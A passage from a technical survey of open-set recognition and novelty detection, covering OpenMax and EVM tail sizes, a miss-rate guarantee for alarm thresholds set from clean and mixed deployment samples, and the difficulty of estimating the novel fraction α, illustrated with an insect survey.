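The accepted region is also not always finite. Bendale and Boult's proof that OpenMax manages open space risk assumes that its revision of the scores is a monotonic function of distance. This assumption fails when activations are negative, because multiplying a negative number by a factor below 1 raises it. In the three-species example, an input with activations of 3, −20 and −20 is 33 units from A's average, so F is practically 1. Yet the revised activations are 1.0 for A and −4.7 for unknown, so OpenMax gives A a probability of 99.7% and accepts the input. Lowering the two negative activations moves the input further away and increases this probability.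 Rejecting inputs directly on F avoids the problem. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) uses such a rule to detect unknown faults in industrial processes.

The choice of distance also affects whether the region a model accepts is bounded. Bendale and Boult note that cosine distance does not give a compact abating model, because it measures only the angle between two vectors, and two points at a small angle can be very far apart. They combined Euclidean and cosine distance. Rudd and colleagues found that Euclidean distance worked poorly for the EVM on ImageNet and switched to cosine similarity. With cosine similarity, the EVM accepts cones that extend indefinitely in the original feature space, so its ImageNet results come from a version without the finite bound.

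Bendale and Boult do not claim to bound misses. They say that no experiment can tune over all possible unknown classes, and that their tuning is only meant to set a reasonable overall sensitivity. On this view, limiting open space is meant to prevent confident labels on inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. The fooling images and the unrelated insect show that this is useful. In the stream survey, though, it would mostly help with debris and very unusual insects.

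### Tail size, features and newer networks

The theory does not determine how many distances count as extreme. In Bendale and Boult's experiments, a larger tail made OpenMax reject more unknown images but also more known ones, and overall performance on known classes fell when the tail size exceeded 20. Rudd and colleagues write that extreme value theory offers "no principled means of selecting the tail size", although this setting accounts for most of the variation in the EVM's performance. They chose the size by search, using 75 distances for the letters (0.5% of the training set) but 33,998 for ImageNet (about half of the initial training set).

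They argue that the two choices are consistent because each amounts to 0.17 distances per feature dimension per class. That figure is correct for ImageNet, with 4,096 dimensions and 50 classes. For the letters, dividing 75 distances by 16 dimensions and the 15 known classes gives 0.31. The result is close to 0.17 only if all 26 letters are counted as classes.

Choosing the tail size remains difficult in more recent work. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026), which uses extreme value theory to keep false negatives very rare, proves that a suitable tail size exists but states that choosing it is not straightforward in practice. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) applies OpenMax to drone radio signals and selects the tail size on validation data, balancing accuracy on known and unknown classes. Rudd and colleagues hold out some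 known classes and treat them as unknown during tuning. In both cases, the chosen tail size suits future unknown classes only to the extent that they resemble the ones used for tuning.

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) compared both methods with simpler scores. In one of its protocols, with ordinary softmax training, the AUROC on unknown classes was 85.2% for the largest activation, 82.0% for the EVM, 77.3% for the largest softmax probability and 75.9% for OpenMax. Another training method, EOS, raised OpenMax to 82.7% and lowered the EVM to 79.2%, while the largest activation scored 82.9%. Under both training methods, the network's largest activation scored higher than the two methods that fit Weibull distributions.

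Boult, a co-author of both OpenMax and the EVM, has since helped develop *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), an alternative without Weibull fitting. *GHOST* lists three problems with the extreme value methods: sensitivity to outliers and mislabelled data, demanding tuning, and the need to reduce many features to a single distance. It states that even one outlier can dominate a Weibull fit, whereas Rudd and colleagues had claimed that Weibull fitting prevents a small number of outliers from determining the margin.

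GHOST models each feature of each class with a Gaussian distribution. It adds up how many standard deviations the input is from the class average on each feature, then divides the network's largest activation by that total. A low result indicates an unknown input. Rabinowitz and colleagues report statistically significant improvements over other detectors on several networks trained on ImageNet, using four collections of unknown images. The method doesn't require choosing a tail size or distance measure, but its Gaussian curves, like the Weibull ones, describe only the known classes.

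The network that computes the features can matter more than the curve fitted to them. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) tested detectors with 42 pretrained models on a benchmark of 200 ImageNet classes. A score based on the distance to the nearest training examples reached 95.7 out of 100 with DINOv2, 82.9 with its successor DINOv3 and 61.9 with one version of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. The comparison did not include OpenMax or the EVM, but both also rely on distances between features, so a tail size tuned for one network may not suit another.

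## Setting the alarm threshold from a mixed deployment sample

Curves fitted to the known classes cannot bound the miss rate. Liu and colleagues obtain a bound by combining the known-class sample with the unlabelled mixture sample, if the survey's owner knows the alien fraction α or an upper bound on it. Blanchard, Lee and Scott had earlier used the same two kinds of sample to maximise recall at a fixed false alarm rate, whereas Liu and colleagues look for the lowest false alarm rate at a fixed recall.

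### Subtracting the nominal scores

Let F_0(x) be the share of nominal inputs with an anomaly score of x or less, F_a(x) the same share for aliens, and F_m(x) the share for deployment inputs as a whole. Since a fraction α of deployment inputs is alien,

F_m(x) = (1 − α)F_0(x) + αF_a(x).

The clean sample provides an estimate of F_0 and the mixture sample an estimate of F_m. Rearranging gives the distribution that nobody can observe directly:

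F_a(x) = (F_m(x) − (1 − α)F_0(x)) / α.

A detector with its threshold at x misses exactly those aliens that score x or less, so F_a(x) is its miss rate. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Score every input in both samples.
2. For each score u that occurs in either sample, compute F̂_0(u) and F̂_m(u), the shares of the clean and mixture samples that score u or less.
3. Put these into the formula to get F̂_a(u), the estimated miss rate at u.
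4. Set the threshold to the largest u for which F̂_a(u) is at most q, the target miss rate.

Taking the largest such score keeps false alarms as low as the target allows.

Suppose the owner has 1,000 clean specimens and 1,000 from a new survey, knows that α is 10%, and sets q to 5%. The table shows three of the possible thresholds.

| Score u | Clean specimens at or below u | Mixture specimens at or below u | Estimated miss rate | Estimated false alarm rate |
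|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 800 | 722 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 900 | 815 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 960 | 876 | 12% | 4% |

About 900 of the mixture specimens are nominal, and 90% of them, or 810, should score 0.55 or less. In the whole mixture sample, 815 specimens do. The five extra specimens are presumably aliens, and they make up 5% of the 100 aliens in the sample, so the algorithm picks 0.55 from these three thresholds.

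The estimated miss rate is sensitive to sampling error. If 869 mixture specimens had scored 0.60 or less instead of 876, the estimated miss rate at that threshold would also have been 5%, and the algorithm would have picked 0.60. The standard error of that count is about ten specimens, so a difference of seven could easily be chance. Because the estimate involves dividing by α, an error of 0.7 percentage points in F̂_m becomes an error of 7 points in the miss rate.

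The subtraction gives the correct F_a even when the unknown species look exactly like the known ones. F_m then equals F_0, so the formula gives F_a = F_0, and a threshold with 95% recall also has a 95% false alarm rate.

### The theorem

Liu and colleagues prove the guarantee for two samples of n independent draws each, assuming that F_0 and F_a are continuous. For any ε between 0 and 1 − q and any δ between 0 and 1, if

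n > ½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm returns a threshold with a recall of at least 1 − η, where η = q + ε. So η is a miss rate, although the paper calls it the target detection rate in one place. It consists of the miss rate the algorithm aims for, q, and an allowance for sampling error, ε.

The proof uses an inequality that Massart published in 1990. It limits how far an empirical distribution F̂, computed from n independent draws, can stray from the true distribution F:

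P(the largest gap between F̂ and F exceeds t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The error in F̂_a is the error in F̂_m divided by α, minus the error in F̂_0 multiplied by (1 − α)/α. If neither sample's error exceeds t, the error in F̂_a is at most t(2 − α)/α.
2. Setting t = αε/(2 − α) makes this limit equal to ε.
3. With n as large as the theorem requires, each sample's error stays within t with probability at least √(1 − δ). The samples are independent, so both errors stay within t with probability at least 1 − δ.
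4. In that case, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold is at most F̂_a + ε, and the algorithm ensured that F̂_a is at most q.

Massart's inequality holds for every score at once, so the guarantee holds even though the algorithm uses the data to choose a threshold. For the same reason, the owner may look at the estimated false alarm rates before choosing q.

The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the scores, but it does treat the detector as fixed. If the owner trains the detector on the same clean specimens later used to compute F̂_0, those specimens may get lower scores than new ones of the same species. Liu and colleagues use Isolation Forest, a detector built from many random decision trees, and score each clean input using only the trees that were not trained on it. They recommend this method for real applications because it needs no separate validation set. This method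 comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions but doesn't strictly meet them, because each clean input still affects the scores of the others.

With δ, ε and q all at 5%, the theorem guarantees a recall of at least 90% for the following sample sizes.

| Alien fraction α | Inputs needed in each sample | Aliens in the mixture sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 315,000 | 31,500 |
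| 1% | 34.6 million | 346,000 |

The owner can reduce these sample sizes by aiming for a lower miss rate q and allowing more sampling error ε. With q close to zero and ε close to 10%, the same 90% recall at α = 10% needs only about 79,000 inputs per sample. But a lower q also lowers the threshold, which causes more false alarms.

A corollary adds an estimate of the resulting false alarm rate. With a somewhat larger sample, the recall guarantee holds and, with the same overall probability of 1 − δ, the false alarm rate is at most

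1 − F̂_0(threshold) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

At α = 10%, this raises the requirement from 315,000 to about 366,000 inputs per sample, and the square root is only 0.24 percentage points. The owner therefore learns the false alarm rate much more precisely than the recall. The corollary does not let the owner choose both, because the overlap between the two score distributions determines which combinations are possible.

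### When aliens are rare

The required sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/α². Extra clean data help only up to a point, since an owner who knew F_0 exactly would still need 7.4 million mixture inputs at α = 1% for the same argument to hold.

Some of this difficulty seems inherent to the problem. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) studies a task that is easier in one respect, deciding whether a sample contains any contamination when examples of both the clean and the contaminating class are available. The smallest contaminating fraction that its test can detect generally shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so detecting a fraction α again takes on the order of 1/α² inputs. If contaminants fall in some region where clean inputs never do, the smallest detectable fraction shrinks like 1/n, and on the order of 1/α inputs are enough.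 Good separation between aliens and nominal inputs can therefore reduce the data needed, but the theorem of Liu and colleagues does not account for it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a lower recall may be acceptable when aliens are rare. The theorem supports this if the owner cares about missed aliens as a share of all inputs, because the required sample size depends almost entirely on the product αε. At α = 1%, an ε of 50% requires about 346,000 inputs per sample. With q at 5%, recall is then at least 45%, so missed aliens make up at most 0.55% of all inputs, compared with 1% without a detector. Liu and colleagues see little choice but to collect more data or accept more false alarms when a single undetected alien poses a serious threat.

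The owner could also collect a mixture sample with an unusually high fraction of aliens. The guarantee covers future batches with any alien fraction, as long as their aliens come from the same distribution as the sample's. If unknown species made up half the specimens at one site, the owner would need 7,900 specimens per sample instead of 34.6 million. But the unknown species at that site would have to occur in the same proportions, relative to one another, as in the streams where the detector will operate. The known species there would also have to match the clean sample.

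Liu and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed total of inputs between n_0 clean and n_m mixture inputs. If both samples get half of the permitted failure probability δ, the guaranteed error is

ε = (1/α) × √(ln(4/δ)/(2n_m)) + ((1 − α)/α) × √(ln(4/δ)/(2n_0)),

which is smallest when n_m/n_0 = (1 − α)^(−2/3). The mixture sample should then contain 52% of the inputs at α = 10%, 61% at α = 50% and 82% at α = 90%. When α is large, allowing the mixture sample a larger part of δ improves the result further.

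When aliens are rare, the exact split between clean and mixture samples hardly matters. The formula reduces ε by less than 0.1% at α = 10%, and by about 2% at α = 50%, compared with two equal samples. It also treats all inputs as equally hard to obtain, although a taxonomist has to label each clean specimen but not the mixture sample.

### Tests with a known alien fraction

Liu and colleagues first tested the algorithm on synthetic data. Each nominal input consisted of nine independent measurements from a standard normal distribution. For each alien, three or four randomly chosen measurements had a mean of 3 instead of 0, so there were many kinds of alien. The clean and mixture samples were the same size, the target recall was 95%, and the researchers repeated each setting 100 times. They measured the error rates on another 20,000 nominal inputs and 20,000 aliens.

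The table shows the smallest and largest samples for three alien fractions. The fourth column follows from figures that Liu and colleagues report for judging how loose the theorem is. The fifth follows from the theorem with δ at 5%. The last column gives the false alarm rate at the threshold where recall is exactly 95%.

| α | Inputs per sample | Mean recall | Recall reached in 95 of 100 runs | Guaranteed recall | Mean false alarm rate | False alarm rate at the ideal threshold |
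|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 71.0% | 39% | None | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 91.8% | 85% | None | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 100 | 90.6% | 78% | None | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 95.1% | 92% | 67% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 100 | 95.2% | 89% | 51% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 95.0% | 94% | 91% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Recall fell short of the target when aliens were few, partly because a mixture sample of 100 inputs contains only one alien when α is 1%. The fourth step of the algorithm also contributes to the shortfall. If chance pushes F̂_a below q at some score above the correct threshold, the algorithm picks that score. If chance pushes F̂_a up at such a score, the choice of threshold doesn't change.

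The average false alarm rate doesn't show how unstable the threshold can be. With 10,000 inputs and α at 1%, the mean rate was 5.4%, but half of the runs had a rate of 0.6% or less, so a minority must have had very high rates.

A true distribution function never decreases, but F̂_a can decrease as the score rises and can be negative. The usual remedy is isotonic regression, which replaces the estimate with the closest curve that never decreases. Liu and colleagues found that this did not improve the algorithm overall. At α = 1% with 100 inputs, it raised mean recall from 71.0% to 92.9% but also raised the mean false alarm rate from 3.3% to 50.9%. Even at α = 10% with 10,000 inputs, the false alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 19.2%. The 2018 version of the paper repeated the synthetic tests with a second detector, LODA, and obtained similar results.

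The theorem is very conservative. At α = 10%, 95 of 100 runs with 10,000 inputs reached a recall of 92%, but the theorem would guarantee that recall only with about 862,000 inputs. At α = 1%, the guarantee would require 9.3 million inputs to match the result obtained in practice with 10,000.

One likely reason is that Massart's inequality bounds the largest error across all scores, and errors tend to be largest near the middle of a distribution. With a good detector, the threshold is far out in the upper tail of the nominal scores. If 98.6% of nominal inputs score below it, as in the synthetic data, the standard error of F̂_0 there is less than a quarter of its value at the median. But an owner who relies on this gap between theory and practice no longer has a guarantee.

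The researchers then used real data, treating some classes as nominal and the rest as alien. Six data sets came from the UCI repository, a public collection for testing learning algorithms. The others were MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs and was split into 200 nominal classes and 800 alien ones. They scored inputs with Isolation Forest, except on Tiny ImageNet, where they used a neural network classifier. The target recall was again 95%, and they tested each threshold on mixture inputs not used to set it.

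| Data set | Inputs per sample | Recall, α = 10% | False alarm rate, α = 10% | Recall, α = 40% | False alarm rate, α = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | 802 | 89.8% | 23.6% | 94.3% | 24.4% |
| Page blocks | 1,112 | 90.5% | 18.8% | 94.7% | 16.0% |
| Optical digits | 1,492 | 90.8% | 23.1% | 94.9% | 21.6% |
| Landsat | 1,600 | 90.2% | 34.8% | 94.2% | 44.7% |
| Shuttle | 8,777 | 95.2% | 0.2% | 95.1% | 0.1% |
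| Covertype | 10,000 | 91.9% | 79.0% | 94.8% | 85.0% |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 93.6% | 34.0% | 95.0% | 32.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5,263 | 91.2% | 63.8% | 94.9% | 67.3% |

Recall was close to the target when α was 40%. At α = 10%, it was several points lower on most data sets, and the theorem's guaranteed minimum recall is 25% or less for the four smallest.

False alarm rates varied far more, from 0.06% to 85.05% across all the UCI tests. At the upper end, the detector was hardly more useful than raising an alarm for 95% of inputs at random. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how well the detector separates aliens from nominal inputs in each data set. Poor separation probably also explains why recall fell short on Covertype at α = 10% but not on Shuttle, despite similar sample sizes. On Covertype, most nominal inputs score above the threshold, so sampling errors in the two distributions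 are larger at that point.

False alarm rates also depend on details of the set-up. In the 2018 version, Liu and colleagues reported rates of only 3.6% to 26.9% on its UCI data sets, with different sample sizes. On Landsat at α = 40%, the rate was 4.6% with LODA in the 2018 version and 44.7% with Isolation Forest in the later one, although the nominal classes and target were the same. The choice of detector may not explain this gap, because Liu and colleagues described the two detectors' performance as similar in 2018.

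### When only an upper bound on α is available

The owner of the insect survey may know from experience that unknown species never exceed 10% of a sample without knowing their exact share. Liu and colleagues show that the algorithm can use an upper bound, α′, in place of α. The guarantee still holds, with α′ also replacing α in the required sample size, provided that the detector is *admissible*. This means that

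F_0(x) ≥ F_m(x) for every score x,

or equivalently that, at every threshold, aliens are at least as likely as nominal inputs to raise an alarm.

If α′ is too high, the algorithm no longer estimates F_a but a blend of alien and nominal scores:

(α/α′)F_a + (1 − α/α′)F_0.

When the detector is admissible, this blend is never below F_a, so the algorithm errs on the safe side by overestimating the miss rate. Liu and colleagues expect most reasonable detectors to be admissible, but the variational autoencoder that gave most handwritten digits higher typicality scores than the clothing it was trained on is not. The original theorem, which uses the exact α, would still cover that detector.

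A loose bound reduces the data needed but can make the detector useless. Suppose the true α is 1% and the owner uses 10%. The theorem then requires 315,000 inputs per sample instead of 34.6 million, but nominal scores now make up 90% of the blend. To keep only 5% of the blend below the threshold, the detector can accept at most 5.6% of nominal inputs. At least 94% of nominal inputs would therefore raise an alarm, even with a perfect scoring function and unlimited data.

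Smaller overestimates can also cause many more false alarms. Liu and colleagues raised α′ above the true value by 0.2 to 1 percentage points on the UCI data sets, with α at 10%, 20% and 40%. Recall rose by 0.1 to 4.7 points, while the false alarm rate rose by as much as 24.6 points. In the 2018 version, the largest such increase was 33.6 points.

The effect of overstating α depends on the size of the error relative to α. With unlimited data and a detector that separates aliens perfectly, the blend produces no false alarms as long as α′ is at most α/(1 − q). If q is 5%, the owner can overstate α by about 5% of its value, which is half a percentage point when α is 10% and 2 points when it is 40%. The results on Shuttle, where the scores separate the classes very well, fit this pattern. Using 10.8% when α was 10% raised the false alarm rate from 0.2% to 17.4%, while using 40.8% when α was 40%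 left it at 0.1%.

Understating α is worse for safety, because it voids the guarantee. If α is 10% and the owner uses 9%, a nearly perfect detector with a target miss rate of 5% will miss about 14.5% of aliens, even with unlimited data.

### What has to stay the same

The method needs no assumption about where aliens lie, such as a gap between them and the known classes, but their distribution must stay fixed. The guarantee does not cover a species that arrives after the owner sets the threshold, and a changing mix of alien species can also lower recall.

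The nominal inputs in the clean and mixture samples must also share one distribution. Suppose 90% of clean specimens score below a certain threshold, but only 89% of the nominal specimens in the mixture sample do, because the mix of known species is different. The algorithm attributes this difference to aliens. If the alien fraction α is 10%, it underestimates the miss rate at that threshold by 9 percentage points, and if α is 1%, by 99 points. Larger samples do not correct this error. Once the threshold is set, though, changes among the known species affect only the false alarm rate.

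Positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture, relies on a similar assumption. Chung and colleagues (2024) explain the connection in *Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift*. Nominal inputs are the labelled class, and the assumption is that each has the same chance of appearing in the clean sample.

Wald and Saria (2023), in *Birds of an Odd Feather*, relax the requirement of an unchanged nominal distribution. They allow the known population to change as long as events that were rare in past data have a bounded frequency in the new data. In the insect survey, a known but very rare kind of larva could become more common, up to a limit. They prove that their method detects a novel category under this assumption, which is a different aim from catching a stated share of the category's members. They motivate the method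 with the detection of new subgroups of patients and report favourable results on real data sets.

Massart's inequality also requires independent draws within each sample. If insects of one species arrive in groups, 10,000 specimens carry less information than 10,000 independent ones, so the theorem's sample sizes are too small.

Liu and colleagues suggest basing the bound on α on domain knowledge, earlier data or inspection of part of the deployment sample. A taxonomist who identifies 1,000 randomly chosen specimens and finds 100 aliens can be about 95% confident that α is below 11.7%. If α is 10%, that bound is too high by 17% of α's value, and even a perfect detector raises false alarms when the excess is more than 5%.

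## Estimating what share of inputs is novel

A taxonomist who identifies 1,000 specimens can bound the alien fraction α, but only loosely. We can also use the clean and mixture samples to learn about α without further labels. Statisticians call this *mixture proportion estimation*, which means estimating the weight of one component of a mixture from a sample of the mixture and a sample of that component. Here the component is the nominal distribution, and its weight is 1 − α.

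The threshold algorithm of Liu and colleagues requires α, the share of inputs that are novel, or an upper bound on it. If the value used is too low, the algorithm's guarantee on recall no longer holds, so the direction of an estimator's errors matters as much as their size.

### The data do not determine α

Suppose 900 of 1,000 specimens in a survey look like known species and 100 do not. Two explanations predict the same data. The sample may contain 900 known specimens and 100 novel ones, or it may contain 800 known specimens and 200 novel ones, half of which have the same distribution of measurements as the known species.

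The same trick works for any mixture. For every α′ above α,

F_m = (1 − α′)F_0 + α′F_a′, where F_a′ = ((α′ − α)F_0 + αF_a) / α′.

This moves some of the nominal distribution into the alien component and leaves the mixture unchanged. In the extreme case, α′ is 1 and every input in the deployment sample is an alien.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, therefore chose a different target, the smallest alien fraction that can explain the data. Written α_0, it is the smallest γ for which

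(F_m − (1 − γ)F_0) / γ

is a valid distribution function. They prove that exactly one decomposition of the mixture has this property whenever the mixture differs from the nominal distribution. In that decomposition, the alien distribution contains no share of the nominal one. They call such an alien distribution "proper", and later papers call it *irreducible*. If the real alien distribution is irreducible, α_0 equals α. Otherwise α_0 is smaller.

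Much of the later literature uses a different notation. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, write κ(F|H) for the largest share of a distribution H that a distribution F can contain. If F is the mixture and H the nominal distribution, κ(F|H) is 1 − α_0, so an estimator that overstates κ understates the alien fraction. Let κ_a be the largest share of the nominal distribution that the alien distribution can contain. Their formula then becomes

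α_0 = α(1 − κ_a).

They also express κ(F|H) as the lowest ratio of the two densities, f_m/f_0, among inputs that the nominal distribution can produce.

Irreducibility holds if some nominal inputs fall where aliens never do, even if the aliens don't look unusual. It can also hold when the two distributions overlap everywhere. For example, if nominal scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and alien scores are normal with mean 3 and the same standard deviation, the ratio of alien to nominal density approaches zero at very low scores, so κ_a is zero. If the standard deviation of the alien scores is 2 instead, the ratio never falls below 11%, and α_0 is only 89% of α. A varied collection of unknown species could easily have this wider spread.

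The value of α_0 also depends on what the system measures. Some inputs may be clearly nominal from their full set of features but have the same anomaly scores as some aliens. Computing α_0 from scores can therefore lower it but never raise it.

### How a low estimate affects recall

Suppose the alien fraction α is 20% and nominal scores are uniform between 0 and 1. Half of the aliens have the same score distribution as nominal inputs, and the other half have scores uniform between 1 and 2. In the mixture, 90% of inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 10% between 1 and 2. The smallest alien fraction that could produce this mixture, α_0, is 10%, with every alien scoring above 1. A consistent estimator of α_0 will approach 10% as the samples grow.

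| | With the estimate, 10% | With the true α, 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred alien scores | All between 1 and 2 | Half between 0 and 1, half between 1 and 2 |
| Threshold for a recall of 95% | 1.05 | 0.1 |
| Actual recall | 47.5% | 95% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 90% |

The detector misses more than half of the aliens, but with the lower estimate it appears to catch 95% of them with no false alarms. More data would not reveal the error, because a population with 10% aliens, all scoring above 1, would produce samples with exactly the same distribution.

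With unlimited data, using α_0 in place of α still gives a recall of at least (1 − q)α_0/α, where q is the target miss rate. In the example, the recall equals this minimum, 47.5%. The aliens that α_0 leaves out have, as a group, the same distribution of scores as nominal inputs, so any threshold flags them at the false alarm rate. The survey still counts them as known species, though an owner might reasonably decide that they are not worth pursuing. The owner also cannot tell what the detector's recall is, because α_0/α is unknown.

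### How the estimators work

The simplest estimators compare how much of each sample a detector accepts. Nominal inputs make up 1 − α of the mixture, so any detector must accept at least 1 − α times as large a share of the mixture as of the nominal inputs. Rearranging gives

α ≥ 1 − (share of mixture accepted) / (share of nominal inputs accepted).

Blanchard and colleagues prove that the highest such bound, over all possible detectors, equals α_0. In the earlier threshold example, where α is 10%, the bounds are 9.8%, 9.4% and 8.8%, from the lowest threshold to the highest. Lower thresholds accept fewer aliens, so their bounds are closer to the true value, but they also leave fewer specimens to count, which increases the sampling error.

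Scott's 2015 estimator uses this idea with a classifier trained to separate the clean sample from the mixture sample. Each threshold of the classifier gives one point on a curve, with the share of clean inputs flagged on the horizontal axis and the share of the mixture flagged on the vertical axis. The ratio in the formula is the slope of the line from a point on this curve to the top right corner, and the estimate is 1 minus the smallest slope.

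Ramaswamy and colleagues (2016) represent each distribution as a single point in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, a space of functions. The point for the mixture lies on the line between the nominal and alien points, at a distance from the nominal point proportional to α. Each candidate γ implies a position for the alien point, and a smaller γ puts it farther from the nominal point. If γ is too small, the implied point no longer represents a probability distribution. Their two estimators search for the smallest γ that still gives a nearly valid point. KM1 applies a cut-off to the distance from the valid points, and KM2 to the gradient of that distance.

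Patra and Sen's estimator, also from 2016, directly checks whether the implied distribution function is valid. In the uniform example, γ = 5% implies a density of −1 for alien scores between 0 and 1, which is impossible. The density there is zero at γ = 10% and 0.5 at γ = 20%, so both values of γ are valid. For each γ, Patra and Sen use isotonic regression to find the closest valid distribution function and measure its distance from the implied one. This distance multiplied by γ converges to zero if γ is at least α_0 and to a positive number if γ is lower.

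With finite samples the distance is never exactly zero, so the estimator needs a rule for how small is small enough. Liu and colleagues propose a bootstrap, which simulates sampling error by drawing new samples from the estimated distributions:

1. Start with γ = 0.5% and compute the distance.
2. Build many artificial mixture samples, drawing nominal inputs from the clean sample and aliens from the closest valid distribution, in the proportions that γ implies.
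3. Compute the distance for each artificial sample.
4. If the original distance lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the artificial ones, return γ. Otherwise raise γ by 0.5 percentage points and repeat.

They describe the two percentiles as entirely heuristic. A higher upper limit would tend to give a lower estimate of α.

### Which way the estimators err

Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators on their synthetic data, with α at 10%, 20% and 40%, samples of 100 to 1,000 inputs, and 100 repetitions per setting. They tested two versions each of KM1 and KM2, one using the original inputs and one using anomaly scores. C-ROC and C-PS apply the methods of Scott and of Patra and Sen to the output of a random forest, while ROC applies Scott's method to kernel logistic regression. SPY adds some clean inputs to the mixture sample and uses their classifier scores to decide which other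 inputs are reliably alien. It then trains a second classifier on those inputs, and its estimate is the share of the mixture that this classifier labels alien.

| Estimator | Error on the synthetic data |
|---|---|
| ROC, C-ROC | Tend to underestimate α |
| KM1, KM2 on original inputs | Tend to overestimate α, severely when α and the sample are both small |
| KM1, KM2 on anomaly scores | Tend to overestimate α, slightly less |
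| Bootstrap version of Patra–Sen | Tends to overestimate α |
| C-PS | No direction reported |
| SPY | Does not approach α as the sample grows |

The other eight estimators moved towards the true α as the samples grew.

Liu and colleagues then combined five of the estimators with their threshold algorithm on the six UCI data sets, omitting the four kernel versions because they take too much computation. SPY consistently overestimated α and so produced many false alarms. The other four performed similarly to one another. On the larger data sets, their estimates came closer to the true α, and their recall and false alarm rates came closer to those obtained using the true α.

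The bootstrap method was among the best except on Covertype, where it seriously underestimated α when it used Isolation Forest scores. The other methods, which used classifiers trained on the original features, still estimated α well there. This is consistent with the idea that scores can hide differences visible in the full inputs.

Liu and colleagues recommend computing the bootstrap, C-PS and C-ROC estimates, then using the bootstrap estimate if all three are similar and the C-ROC estimate if they are not. Using C-ROC is questionable for an owner who prioritizes recall, because it tends to underestimate α. In procedures that control FDR, however, underestimating α is the cautious error. Agreement among the estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, since all three methods estimate α_0 rather than α.

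The experiments hardly test that weakness. Liu and colleagues note that α_0 is approximately equal to α in their synthetic data. Zhu and colleagues observe that irreducibility holds in many classification data sets, including those in the UCI repository, and they had to alter such data to study cases where it fails. The comparison therefore shows how well the estimators find α_0, but gives little evidence about populations in which α_0 and α differ.

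### Why no upper bound is available

Blanchard and colleagues turn the earlier inequality into a lower confidence bound on α by adding a margin for sampling error to the share of the mixture sample accepted and subtracting a margin from the share of the clean sample accepted. If every detector is a threshold on a score, Massart's inequality gives the margins. If each sample in the threshold example had 10,000 specimens, with the counts in the same proportions, the owner could be 95% confident that α is at least 6.3%. With 1,000 specimens in each sample, the lower bound would be zero, so the method could not show that there are any aliens.

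Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound on the novel share α exists without further assumptions. Their theorem covers any procedure whose upper bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every nominal distribution, every irreducible alien distribution and every α. Whatever the data, such a procedure returns a bound below 100% with probability at most δ if the nominal distribution is *weakly diffuse*, meaning that there are sets of inputs with arbitrarily small but positive nominal probability. Any distribution with a continuous part is weakly diffuse.

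The uniform example shows the idea of the proof. Some tiny interval between 0 and 1 contains one in a million nominal scores. In a second, hypothetical population, every deployment input is an alien, and the aliens follow the original mixture's distribution except that none falls in this interval. Since nominal inputs occur there, the new alien distribution is irreducible, and α_0 is 100%.

A sample of 10,000 inputs from the original mixture has less than a 1% chance of including any from the interval. Otherwise, the sample could equally have come from the second population. A procedure that often reported an upper bound such as 15% for the original mixture would therefore report it almost as often for the second population, where the correct answer is 100%. Making the interval smaller extends the argument to samples of any size.

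This result holds even under irreducibility, because both populations can satisfy that assumption. Irreducibility ensures that the two distributions determine α, but the owner has only samples from them. Blanchard and colleagues note that a nontrivial bound is possible if the set of possible inputs is finite.

Blanchard and colleagues also give a consistent estimator, one that converges to α_0 with probability 1 as both samples grow, whatever the distributions. Consistency only describes the limit, so it is compatible with their other result, that for any fixed sample sizes and any estimator, some choice of distributions makes the average error exceed a positive constant. The constant in their proof implies an average absolute error of at least one sixth, or about 17 percentage points, even with millions of inputs. An owner who has a consistent estimate therefore doesn't know whether the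 samples are large enough for it to be accurate. Their estimator is also built from lower confidence bounds, so it will usually underestimate α_0, which is the wrong direction for recall.

The owner can put an upper bound on α if they know of a region that contains nominal inputs but no aliens, which the literature calls an *anchor set*. Suppose aliens never score below a known threshold, and 2,000 of 10,000 clean specimens and 1,800 of 10,000 mixture specimens score below it. The ratio of the two counts gives a nominal share of 90%, and α is at most about 14% with 95% confidence. If a few aliens do score below the threshold, this calculation understates α.

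The earlier bound of 11.7%, from identifying 1,000 random specimens, is tighter than the 14% bound, but both are too loose for the threshold algorithm. If α is 10% and the target recall is 95%, even a perfect detector would raise alarms for about two thirds of nominal inputs with the 11.7% bound, and for more than 80% with the 14% bound.

Not knowing α also limits how well a system can learn to detect aliens. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) studies positive-unlabelled learning when α is unknown. However, if some detector in the chosen class makes no errors, the learner doesn't need α. It can consider only the detectors that accept every clean input and select the one that flags the most mixture inputs.

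If no detector in the class is perfect, no learner can be sure of getting arbitrarily close to the best one without knowing α or making other assumptions. The strongest general guarantee is the best detector's error multiplied by

max(α, 1 − α) / min(α, 1 − α).

This factor is 9 when α is 10% and 99 when α is 1%. If the best detector misjudges 0.1% of inputs and α is 1%, the learner can guarantee only that its error is at most about 9.9%. A detector that accepts every input would have an error of 1%.

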